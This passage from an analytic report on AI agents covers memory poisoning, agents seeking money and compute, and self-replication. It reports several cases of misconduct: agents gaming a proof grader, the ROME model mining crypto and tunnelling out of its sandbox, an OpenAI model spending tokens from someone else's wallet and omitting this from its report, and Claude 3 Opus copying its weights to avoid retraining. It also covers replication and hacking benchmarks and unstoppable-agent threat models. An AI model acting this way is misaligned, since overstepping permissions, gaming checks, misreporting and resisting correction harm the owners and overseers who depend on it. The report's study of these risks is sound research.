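A refusal doesn't show that an agent is safe from an attack. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. But the setup was unusually exposed. A later version of *Agents of Chaos* acknowledges that its setup went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent's communication channels. Those breaches don't represent how a carefully configured personal assistant would behave, but they are relevant to any agent that an owner opens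 to the public.

### When the reactions come from other agents

Agents can share bad corrections in the same way that Doug shared good ones. Ash sent the constitution link to Jarvis without being told to. In tests on ten agents, *MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned text corrupted behaviour more often when it came from other agents or tools than when it came from users. Anderson concludes more generally in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe by itself.

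Agreement between agents is also weaker evidence than agreement between strangers, because agents may run on the same model, read the same false post, or belong to the same person. In February 2026, the security firm Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for agents, belonged to 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. By 6 June, the site claimed 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000, or 7%, were human-verified.

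If a developer trained on ratings from such accounts, an owner with 88 agents could supply 100 poisoned examples by having each agent rate two answers. In the *LLM Hypnosis* tests, that many still worked when mixed with 10,000 honest examples. As far as anyone has shown, Moltbook's votes don't feed this kind of training, but the number of accounts would clearly be a poor measure of how many people hold an opinion.

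It was also hard to know whether a post came from an agent. A Wired journalist posted by copying the commands that agents use. In February Moltbook added a puzzle that models can read faster than people, but a person can have a model solve it. An exposed database had let anyone take control of any agent on the site, so a post from a real agent's account could have been written by someone else.

Observers still disagree about how much of the activity was autonomous. CNBC reported that posts and comments appeared to follow explicit human instructions, and The Verge linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote. Beltoft and colleagues analysed more than 500 posts proposing new languages for agents, some of them meant to evade human oversight. But readers can't tell from the text of a post whether a person asked for it.

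*Agents of Chaos* describes a Moltbook post whose background is known. An agent called Ash published a long post about wiping its email because a person, Chris, had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash wrote the account itself and presented the episode as a success. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the researcher's password, although the researcher had asked for the deletion. An agent that learned from Moltbook could have stored that accusation as fact. Across the study, people started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely scheduled work for themselves unless their owners directed them to.

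### One hundred agents and a faulty grader

A Google DeepMind experiment offers better evidence on whether agents check one another, because the researchers controlled the setting and could read everything. The agents' weights stayed fixed and the public did not take part, so any learning came from shared files and messages. Clark's *Import AI 472* and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describe the results.

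The researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and told them that cheating would earn no credit. The agents could post on a message board, send private messages and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found that it could change the meaning of the symbols in a problem, which made a hard statement trivially true, and the grader accepted the proof. Other agents found the false proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had used it to "solve" all 34 remaining problems.

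Clark reports that nine agents cheated readily, five refused at first but later joined in, 24 objected, and the other 62 never noticed. The five that changed their minds had seen others cheat without penalty, and that feedback influenced them more than the written rule did. Each problem also closed as soon as someone submitted an accepted proof, so an honest agent could lose its work to a faster cheat.

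More agents objected to the cheating than took part in it. One audited the library and warned three others privately. Another confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, and warned everyone on the message board. But the agents couldn't dispute a proof, remove it or penalise whoever had submitted it. They could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until after the run.

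The cheating spread and continued even after peers detected it. The Next Web reports that the pattern recurred in independent runs. The contest may have made the cheating worse by rewarding speed. A better grader would have blocked this trick, but the researchers argue that patching graders can't keep up because cheats adapt quickly. They also note that agents used the same channels to spread the trick and to expose it, so cutting off communication would have removed the peer checks too.

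### Defences and what they cost

A source label records whether a piece of text came from the owner, a stranger, a tool or another agent. However, a language model processes instructions and data as the same kind of tokens. Shapira and colleagues argue that this prevents it from reliably authenticating an instruction. A label is therefore more useful if ordinary software enforces it, for example by refusing to save anything from a stranger as an owner's preference. The label also has to stay attached when the agent summarises its notes. If "a stranger's email asked for invoices" becomes "forward invoices", the software can no longer check who made the request.

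*Agents of Chaos* suggests putting the owner's permanent Discord user ID in the agent's instructions, so that someone who changes their display name to the owner's couldn't fool the agent in a new channel. This takes little effort, but it works only on Discord. It also wouldn't have stopped the constitution attack, which involved no impersonation.

An operator can limit who may teach the agent. If only the owner can add lasting lessons, strangers have much less influence, but the agent also loses useful corrections. For example, a shoe shop's agent couldn't learn from a customer that its size chart was wrong until the owner approved the change. Suspicion has drawbacks too. Doug refused to arrange a meeting between a researcher and Andy. If Andy really had lost his accounts, Doug and Mira's refusals would have left him with no way to convince them.

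When many users' ratings train the same weights, a developer could cap each person's influence. The *LLM Hypnosis* results suggest capping it on each subject as well as overall, because a small attack can dominate a subject that few others rate. A cap on each subject would also slow learning from the few honest experts on it, and someone with many accounts could still get around the cap.

Filters can remove suspicious text before it enters memory. In *MemPoison*, memory sanitisation reduced the corruption rate to 27%, compared with 55% to 67% for undefended agents. Accuracy on clean tasks was 93%, within the 91% to 97% range of undefended agents, so the filter appears to make agents only slightly less useful, if at all. But it let through 37% of the most difficult attacks. Yang and colleagues point out that some records look harmless when the agent saves them and become harmful only in combination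 with others.

Another option is for the agent to remember less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving more helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. The MemoryDojo results roughly fit this. A-MEM and Memora answered the most recall questions correctly and were also the most affected by poison, while Letta resisted the poison completely in the full-memory test but recalled less. However, five systems are too few to establish a rule, and Mem0 had the worst recall without being the safest. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports little work so far on dedicated defences.

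Delayed learning means holding new lessons for a time before they take effect. Microsoft withdrew Tay in about a day, so a two-day hold would have kept any lessons from the trolls out of its replies. It wouldn't have stopped Tay from repeating phrases on command. In the DeepMind experiment, an hour's wait before proofs entered the library would have slowed the copying and given the organisers time to read the complaints.

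But a delay also holds back good lessons. An agent that learns a shop has closed would keep sending people there until the delay ended. Delaying training also means using older data, which Cursor tries to avoid. And a delay helps only if someone examines the lesson or the harm appears before it ends. A planted memory that affects the agent only when the owner asks about invoices could pass through a week's delay unnoticed.

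## How agents obtain money, accounts and computing power

An agent with a wallet, several accounts and a rented server can do more for its owner than one with only an email address, but it can also do more damage if someone misleads it. It might seek these resources because its operator told it to, because its task requires them, or because training rewarded it for having them.

Agents sometimes seek money because their operators tell them to. The programmer Simon Willison describes one case, in which the nonprofit Sage told the four agents in its AI Village to raise money for charity. An agent may also need money for a task when its instructions don't mention any, for example if an app has to run on a paid server. And an agent trained to increase an account balance will tend to repeat whatever increased it, whether that was good work or begging.

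### Why most goals are easier to reach with more resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would try to acquire resources whatever its goal was, unless its designers specifically prevented this. A chess-playing machine, for example, would have a reason to acquire money, because money buys computing power and more computing power would help it find better moves. The same reasoning applies to an agent that books travel or proves theorems. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

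Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that, in some environments, the best plan for most goals is one that keeps more options open. Suppose an agent can stay broke, which leads to one outcome, or earn some money first, which lets it choose among three others. If each outcome's score is drawn independently from the same distribution, all four are equally likely to score highest, so a perfect planner earns the money first three-quarters of the time. If money opens up n outcomes instead of three, the share is n/(n + 1), which is about 95% for n = 20. The example assumes that neither the delay nor the work of earning the money lowers the agent's score.

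The usual objection to applying the theorem to trained language models is that it describes a perfect planner with a random goal. Developers choose what to reward, so a model's goal isn't random, and training strengthens behaviour that earned rewards in the past, which is different from finding the best possible plan. A model trained to answer customers' emails may never have been rewarded for obtaining money, so nothing has taught it to try. Turner himself has criticised using the theorem as evidence about trained models.

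Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that even imperfect planners tend to seek power if changing some setting can point them at many different outcomes. Language model agents are at least roughly like this, because the same model works on whatever task its instructions describe.

An agent can also seek money for a more practical reason, without any lasting desire for it. If it is good at finding ways to finish tasks, it will look for money whenever a task requires it. This explanation is easier to defend than Omohundro's argument, but it predicts less. Such an agent would stop looking once it could pay for the task, while the agent Omohundro describes would keep accumulating money.

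### Gifts and speculation: Truth Terminal

The best-known agent to receive a large gift is Truth Terminal, also called Terminal of Truths, a bot that Andy Ayrey built and launched on X in June 2024. According to Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, it negotiated in public with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, asking for $10,000 to $15,000 for adjustments to its model and another $20,000 to $30,000 as "a little bit of financial security". Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

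The bot had also suggested launching a token that only people who interacted with it enough could buy. Users began replying to it in large numbers, hoping to qualify, but that token didn't appear. Instead, the bot's posts about a crude internet meme inspired a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). A memecoin is a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on the popularity of a joke.

Traders who had bought GOAT then coaxed the bot into talking about it, and it eventually posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." The total value of the tokens rose from $4,000 to $19 million. Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches" were now promoting coins, and he said he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions. People with money at stake had changed the bot's behaviour by replying to it, but this doesn't show that it had learned anything lasting.

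Ayrey's remark also hints at how much control he had, because if he could change how mentions reached the bot, he could change what influenced it. Squiffs describes the account as "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence" but adds that it still had operators. The bot also couldn't make the model adjustments it had asked Andreessen to fund, so it depended on people to spend the money on what it had requested.

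Some accounts exaggerated the bot's wealth. In October 2024, the Daily Dot reported on a viral post claiming that the bot had spawned a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. That figure was the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, and most holders of a token like this are traders. A bot holding 1% would have had $1.5 million on paper, and less if it sold everything at once. A sceptical essay in the newsletter brainwormsusa puts the bot's wealth at about a million dollars and attributes it to cryptocurrency donations. The token, GOAT, peaked in November 2024 and had lost more than 90% of its peak value by the end of 2025.

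Unlike an ordinary donor, a speculator who gives tokens to a bot may expect a return. Anyone can create a token linked to a famous bot. If a holder gives the bot some of these tokens and the bot mentions them, the holder's remaining tokens may rise in price. The bot therefore earns money for drawing attention to the token, even if later buyers lose money.

### Selling work to strangers

An agent called Kai Gritun started by contributing code for free. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that it opened a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and sent 103 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 95 projects within two weeks. A CSO Online article reposted on longform.social counts 23 commits (accepted changes) across 22 projects, so nearly a quarter of the projects accepted at least one change.

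The agent then emailed maintainers, the people who look after such projects, offering to work for pay and citing its accepted code as proof of its competence. It also advertised help with setting up and running OpenClaw. Its GitHub profile didn't identify it as an AI, and a maintainer named Lawson learned that it was one only because of the email.

Kai Gritun's accepted code changes are better evidence of skill than most of what agents offer for sale, because maintainers who didn't know that the author was an AI had no reason to accept its code out of curiosity or sympathy. But getting a change accepted doesn't earn money in itself, and offering paid work doesn't mean that anyone bought it. Kai Gritun did clearly gain a public record of contributions, which helps an account look trustworthy to the next project.

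Selling is part of the design of iLands, a platform where people create agents and the company provides the software to run them. Each agent has a balance that falls as it works and that it can refill by earning. In September 2026, iLands agents sent so many emails that several journalists wrote about them. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers to check an article's facts for $20, point out small errors in out-of-print maps, describe what surveillance cameras show, and explain what an AI agent is. Another pitch suggested a story about how agents were selling and "almost nobody's buying".

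Some of the agents researched the people they emailed. One wrote to Ernie Smith, who runs the newsletter Tedium, to correct a myth repeated on his website's error page, and then offered its services as a researcher. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports that he got more than a dozen such messages in three days, most asking for around $25. Two iLands agents emailed the founder of the database company DB Pro after finding his product in a discussion thread, reading its website and tracking down his address. One offered competitor research, the other criticised his pricing and offered marketing help, and both disclosed that they were AI.

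Some agents appealed directly for help. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann 2026, Futurism) describes more than a dozen emails sent over six weeks. One agent, called Yun, had a profile picture that appeared to show a child. It wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform and that its listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. It called looking for work "a survival mechanic for me".

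Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, told Koebler he had received roughly 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for a donation or paid work. iLands founder Kaixin Tang apologised and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. The company added an unsubscribe link.

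Even if Tang's statement is true, the company could still be responsible for the pattern. An agent can start emailing philosophers without being told to if its software gives it an email account, a falling balance and the information that earning money refills the balance. The platform created the task's need for money, so in this case that need is hard to separate from an instruction by the operator.

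### What stopped an agent with $4.75

An agent that sells something needs one account to advertise it and another to receive the payment. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from a sender that called itself Tenner and said it was a Claude agent. Its operator had given it a server, a budget for running the model, and a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75, with 24 hours to turn that into $10. It could not use the operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity checks, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

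In twenty hours, identity checks never stopped it, because other obstacles came first.

| Obstacle | What happened |
|---|---|
| Captchas (puzzles meant to tell people from software) | Blocked it on four Mastodon servers, Substack and most sites in the Lemmy discussion network |
| A data centre's internet address | GitHub refused it; Hacker News let it register but hid its posts from other users |
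| A new account | A Lemmy site deleted its post because the account was less than seven days old |
| Slow payment | Stripe, PayPal, Gumroad, Upwork and Fiverr would all have paid out after the deadline |
| Too little memory | Reddit's sign-up page needed a full browser, which didn't fit on the server |

It also tried a task market built for AI agents, which accepted it without an identity check. The agent estimated from its measurements that the advertised rewards were about twice the money set aside to pay them. The only task that would have paid in time required a stake of $13.27, nearly three times what the agent had.

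The email gives no final balance and contains no request. When a reader suggested that a person pretending to be an AI might have written such messages, Schneier answered "Possibly", though he thought they read like AI writing. The account is therefore unverified, although most of the obstacles are ordinary anti-spam measures.

Several of the barriers agents face depend on time. A seven-day age limit and a two-day payment delay will stop an agent with a 24-hour deadline, but not one that runs for a month. Kai Gritun built up a contribution history in two weeks on GitHub, the site that refused Tenner. Having a company behind the agent also helps. Tangermann notes that iLands boasted in August 2026 that it had more than 700 agents with their own X accounts.

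Email was easier to set up. Tenner ran a mail server without buying a domain or providing a card or phone number by using a free service that gives any internet address a name. It reported that receiving servers accepted six of its seven messages. But according to a delivery note under the email to Schneier, another provider had to relay the message because the sender's own server couldn't reach most mail providers.

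Tenner disclosed that it was an AI at the start of every post and complained that websites blocked it just as they would block an undisclosed bot. If disclosure never helps and sometimes hurts, an agent that learns from which sign-ups succeed has an incentive to stop disclosing. Some websites also set traps for bots. A second email that Schneier published, also from a self-described agent, reports on 257 Lemmy sites that require new users to apply. Eight had put instructions for bots in the application form, and the largest asked bots to answer "24+24", a question that a person would skip.

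### Taking computing power during training

Two agents took resources that nobody had offered them. Neither agent learned from the public, and both incidents happened inside companies that develop AI models.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, a model that writes and runs code. They used reinforcement learning inside a sandbox, which was meant to keep the agent away from other systems. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the training servers for probing the internal network and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

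Mining means doing calculations for a cryptocurrency network in return for coins. It can turn computing power into money without a customer, and it can run on the graphics processors used to train AI models. When alerts flagged suspicious traffic during an agent's training, the researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred across several runs, so the researchers compared the alert times with their training logs. The traffic matched episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code that led to it.

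The agent had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the system to an outside computer that can then send commands back in. This can get around firewalls, which mainly block incoming connections. No prompt included instructions for tunneling or mining, and the tasks required neither. *Let It Flow* calls them "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools.

The word "instrumental" suggests that mining helped the agent reach some goal, but there are other explanations. An unsigned web page, *unintended subgoals*, summarises a dispute over whether ROME was seeking resources or exploiting a badly specified reward. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that the model could have picked up mining from its training data, which would make it more like a habit than a plan. Telling these explanations apart would require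 checking whether episodes with mining earned higher rewards and whether the agent ever tried to use the coins. ROME shows that an agent can divert computing power during training without being asked, but it is weak evidence for a general drive to accumulate resources.

### Taking test money to finish a job

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that was working on a cryptocurrency trading app on 26 June 2026. The model's task was to update the app and get it running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Sepolia charges fees in test tokens, which have little real-world value. The prompt gave the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens.

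The model first tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it wrote a script to check 362 wallet addresses linked to public recovery phrases. A recovery phrase is a list of words that lets anyone who knows it spend what the wallet contains. The script found a wallet with enough tokens, which the model used to pay the fees and finish the task.

The model's logs show that it considered whether it had permission. It decided the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found out three months later, on 25 September, while auditing earlier runs. The company's main concern was that the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of getting permission from the wallet's owner. OpenAI has since added protections against models going online in similar tests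 and extended its monitoring to all model activity.

This fits the practical version of the argument that having goals leads agents to seek resources. The model needed a small sum, looked for it in the permitted way, then took it from someone else, apparently without trying to collect more than the fees required. An agent that takes only what it needs could still do a lot of harm, because the same reasoning would apply to a job that needed real money, and only the model's judgement about value would keep it from taking the money.

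The omission also matters for learning, because someone who rated only the final report could have rewarded the model for taking the tokens. The failed bookings that simulated users couldn't see posed the same problem.

### How long the money lasts

Once an agent has money, the time it can run depends on its costs and income. If it has a balance B, daily costs c and a lower daily income r, it lasts:

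days = B / (c − r)

An agent that has $50, spends $4 a day and earns $1.50 a day loses $2.50 a day, so its money lasts 20 days. Near the break-even point, small changes in income or costs make a large difference to how long the money lasts.

| Daily income | Daily loss | How long $50 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4.00 | 12.5 days |
| $1.50 | $2.50 | 20 days |
| $3.00 | $1.00 | 50 days |
| $3.90 | $0.10 | 500 days |
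| $4.00 or more | None | Indefinitely |

The agent in the last row is self-sustaining, meaning it pays its running costs from what it earns or is given. The formula treats income as steady, but most agents would get it in lumps, and an agent can run out of money the day before a large payment. Trying to earn more can also raise costs, since every email and hour of work uses computing power.

Ernie Smith (2026) reposted figures that Tang published for iLands. The platform measures balances in its own tokens, and about 1,000 tokens represent $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend an average of 230 a day, or 23 cents, so their starting balance would last about 13 to 43 days without income. Yun's 26 days without an order would have used nearly 6,000 tokens at the average rate, so Yun must have started with more than the minimum, spent less than average or received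 tokens in some other way.

Such low costs help to explain the emails. A single $20 job would cover 87 days of costs. If an agent spent its whole budget on sending two pitches a day, and the job itself cost almost nothing, it could break even by selling to one recipient in 174. This calculation leaves out the time the other 173 people spent reading and deleting the emails.

Breaking even is much harder for all the agents together. Tang counted more than 27,000 agents, which at 23 cents each would cost about $6,200 a day. Agents can buy from one another, but this only moves tokens between them. To cover the total, people outside the platform would have to buy about 310 jobs a day at $20 each, and the agents' emails suggest that very few people were buying.

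Only 173 agents, or 0.6%, had run out of tokens, but this is not good evidence that agents can support themselves, because many may have been new and Tang says the company is covering much of the computing cost. Tenner's $10 target has a similar weakness. Tenner's operator paid for the server and the model separately, so reaching the target would have shown that Tenner could make $5.25 but not that it could cover its running costs.

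### Skill, novelty and pity

Most of the evidence on what agents earn unaided is anecdotes and figures from people who promote them. With evidence this thin, the reason someone paid can matter as much as the amount. An agent that earns through skill can expect more work if it keeps doing the job well, but payments made out of curiosity fall as the novelty wears off, and those made out of sympathy are split among more agents as more of them ask.

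Truth Terminal made money mostly because it was novel. Andreessen gave $50,000 to a bot that, unusually, negotiated its own grant in public, and the traders who supported GOAT wanted attention that few other bots could bring. Another bot couldn't expect the same result from the same words, so Truth Terminal's success is poor evidence of how much an average agent could raise.

Many of the iLands emails offered work but relied partly on pity for an agent that needed money, since, as Tangermann points out, a publication wanting AI-written articles could generate them free with ChatGPT. The need was less desperate than it sounded because, according to Tang's figures, an iLands agent whose balance reaches zero enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. Such appeals have reached researchers as well as journalists. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* reports that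 an agent asked Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, for money to continue existing.

Skill is the hardest of the three to find in the sales figures. *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026), a Futurism article, reports that AI-generated products were flooding CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, but nobody was buying them. Some of those products were made by people using AI, so this is only indirect evidence about agents. It suggests that producing something cheaply isn't enough when everyone else can do the same. Kai Gritun's accepted code shows that an agent can do work that experts find useful, but open-source maintainers usually don't pay for contributions.

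Payment is also feedback. An agent that records what brought in money will repeat it, so if a plea earns $20 and a research brief earns nothing, the agent will use its notes to favor pleading. Even without notes, a platform that pauses agents when they run out of money favors whatever behavior keeps their balances up. No one has shown that the iLands agents learned to beg this way. They may have begged because they had similar instructions and models. But the platform's rules would reward an agent that got better at making people feel sorry for it, even if its work never improved.

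## Whether an agent can keep running and copy itself without an operator

An agent that earns enough to cover its costs may still stop when its operator loses interest. The operator usually rents the server, holds the account with the model's developer and knows the passwords. If the server rental ends or the account is closed, the agent can stop running. To run without an operator, it would need to control the server and the account that its money pays for.

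*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that acts without real-time human oversight, gets and manages enough resources without a fixed sponsor, adapts when conditions change, and can move or copy itself so that no single person or company could easily shut it down. The paper assumes that the agent keeps the goal its developer set, such as earning money, and changes only its methods.

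They describe four levels of independence from an operator. At level 1, a sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by stopping a program. At level 2, the agent's income covers its costs, but it still runs on one host that can remove it. At level 3, the agent can set up copies elsewhere, so losing one machine doesn't end it. At level 4, it also rewrites its own methods to get around countermeasures.

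In practice, an agent without an operator would have to meet five conditions.

| Condition | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for hosting | Partly shown | Agents have received gifts and can spend money, but there is no good record of one covering all its costs for months |
| Access to a capable model | Shown in tests | Agents have run copies of freely downloadable models; with other models, a company can cut them off |
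| Holding its own credentials | Partly shown | One project locked its makers out of an agent's accounts, but only for seven days |
| Recovering from failure | Partly shown | Agents repair their own software, but staying on a machine for long periods was a weak point in tests |
| Avoiding shutdown | Not shown | Agents have copied themselves between test machines that nobody was defending |

Nobody has publicly shown an agent that meets all five at once, and many tests aren't designed to measure this. *SOCK* (2025), which proposes a standard test of self-replication, notes that earlier experiments often left out persistence and the cost of computing power.

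Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term, but they also list what is missing. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of freelance projects, even leading agents had success rates as low as 2.5%. That figure is probably out of date because models have improved a lot since then. A more lasting problem is that few tests measure both what an agent earns and what it spends. The paper cites an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post, but gives no figure for its costs.

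Small risks also add up. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each day without a fatal error, it has about a 2.6% chance (0.99³⁶⁵) of lasting a year. Copies can help, because one can carry on after another fails, but only if they don't all make the same mistake. Self-modification could fix some errors, though Qu and colleagues point out that it often breaks things that used to work.

### TEE_HEE: an account its makers couldn't use

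People who followed Truth Terminal could not check that its posts came from the AI, since a human could have written or changed them. Developers from Nous Research and a project called Teleport/Flashbots built TEE_HEE, a bot with its own Twitter account and cryptocurrency wallet, to solve this problem. It posted every 30 minutes.

The bot's software ran inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The developers gave the software an email account and a Twitter account. It changed both passwords to ones it generated inside the environment and closed the other ways into the accounts. It also created its wallet key inside the environment.

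The hardware also produced a signed certificate identifying the program. Outsiders could check part of the claim by comparing the certificate with the published code, although the announcement still had "TODO" in place of some links to the evidence.

The bot depended on people in three ways, according to the same announcement in which Nous Research called the result "truly autonomous". The software would release the passwords to a human administrator after seven days. The bot ran on a single machine that its makers could unplug at any time. It sent its requests to a model through an outside service, OpenRouter, which the makers had to trust to run the model faithfully. The announcement also doesn't describe any way for the bot to pay for its own server.

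TEE_HEE's makers could therefore switch it off but couldn't post in its name. Preventing a bot's makers from posting as the bot may do nothing to prevent them from shutting it down.

### Automaton: an agent that must pay or stop

On paper, Conway Research's Automaton goes further. Conway describes it as the first AI that can earn its own existence, improve itself and replicate without a human, and gives it the slogan "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The program creates a wallet, sells its work, edits its own code and, if it does well, pays to start child agents.

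Each child inherits three rules, which the makers call a constitution. An agent must not do harm, must earn its living through honest work, and may hide its reasoning from strangers. The creator keeps the right to audit the agent. The software records every change to the code and is supposed to prevent the agent from editing the constitution.

COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, a critical analysis, confirms that Automaton has a working codebase but reports no agent or child agent that covered its costs. Automaton is therefore not yet evidence that such an agent can support itself.

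COAI Research objects to the safeguards mainly because the agent's own code enforces them, and the agent can modify much of that code. It also argues that the threat of running out of money will push agents towards deception. That's plausible, since the refund agent learned a bad habit from good ratings alone. But COAI Research bases the argument on Automaton's design and on studies of other systems, and doesn't report what any Automaton agent did when it ran low on money.

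### The warning about unstoppable agents

On 8 June 2026, the University of Bern (2026) announced *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a review by over two dozen researchers for IC3, a group that studies cryptocurrencies. In it, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn about "unstoppable autonomous agents", meaning agents that cannot be shut down. Someone could release one on purpose, or an agent built to provide a service could escape its sandbox and copy itself.

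Cryptocurrency removes some of the usual ways to intervene. An ordinary platform can suspend an agent's account or reverse a fraudulent payment, but payments on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers, are final, and a wallet's owner may be anonymous. Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone could reliably detect and shut down an agent running on infrastructure that no single party controls.

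No known agent can keep running and copy itself without an operator. A blockchain can keep an agent's wallet working, but the model usually runs on an ordinary server whose owner can shut it down. The more realistic worry is that designers will remove the controls one at a time. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which describes an agent with an identity on a public blockchain, works through this possibility. If the agent earns money, its funder can no longer stop it by withholding payment. If sealed hardware holds its keys, the operator can't use them to stop it. If its key can generate keys for child agents, it can reproduce. Each feature is useful on its own, but together they would leave no single operator able to halt the agent. The paper therefore requires that people be able to vote to pause the agent before it is allowed to both earn money and replicate.

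Allen and colleagues also write that copying onto outside computers "remains out of reach". They base this on tests from 2025, and newer results have made the claim outdated.

### What tests of copying have found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran early tests of autonomous replication in 2023. It gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to problems. The agents completed only the easiest ones.

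In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 families. It splits replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, setting up a copy on another computer, and staying there. The models tested could rent computers and write programs that spread, but they struggled with identity checks and with staying on a machine for long.

The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. This standard is lenient, because if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which passes 50% once p is about 6.7%. RepliBench also tested the parts separately, and an agent that can do each part some of the time may rarely do them all in a row.

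Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told agents to break into a practice server with a deliberate weakness and set up a working copy of a model there. The published success rates leave out runs in which the model refused, so the table adds a column that counts refusals as failures.

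| Model | Working copies | Rate without refusals | Rate counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Claude's rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart, and newer models have come out since. But the Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model. Only the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. In a separate run, one instance of Qwen3.6-27B started a chain of copies that reached three more machines in different countries in 2 hours 41 minutes, before the researchers ended the experiment.

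The servers were much easier targets than most real ones. They had none of the usual defences, the researchers told the agent where to find its target, and each machine already had the powerful processors the model needed. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle.

A sequence of steps is also less reliable than any single step. Clark describes another self-spreading agent that found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where the exploit worked, with some ready-made tools. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%.

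In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe Anthropic's tests of whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, though the tests left out some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

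### Ability and inclination

None of these tests involved learning from the public. In Air and colleagues' tests, researchers told the agents to copy models, so the results don't show whether agents would do so on their own. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success on simplified replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it recorded no spontaneous attempts.

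In other experiments, models have tried to copy themselves after being given a reason to. Air and colleagues cite one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. When the model had a chance to copy its weights elsewhere, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

An agent may also copy itself for an ordinary reason, such as handling the load on a service it has to keep available. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of this kind of job, in which an automated process keeps shutting down some of the services. In an earlier experiment that Air and colleagues cite, over half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a group of computers. The makers of some agents, such as Automaton, want them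 to replicate.

### Why the speed of removal matters

Suppose there are N copies of an agent. Each day, every copy makes b new copies on average, and people remove a share d of the total. The number then changes by:

daily change = (b − d) × N

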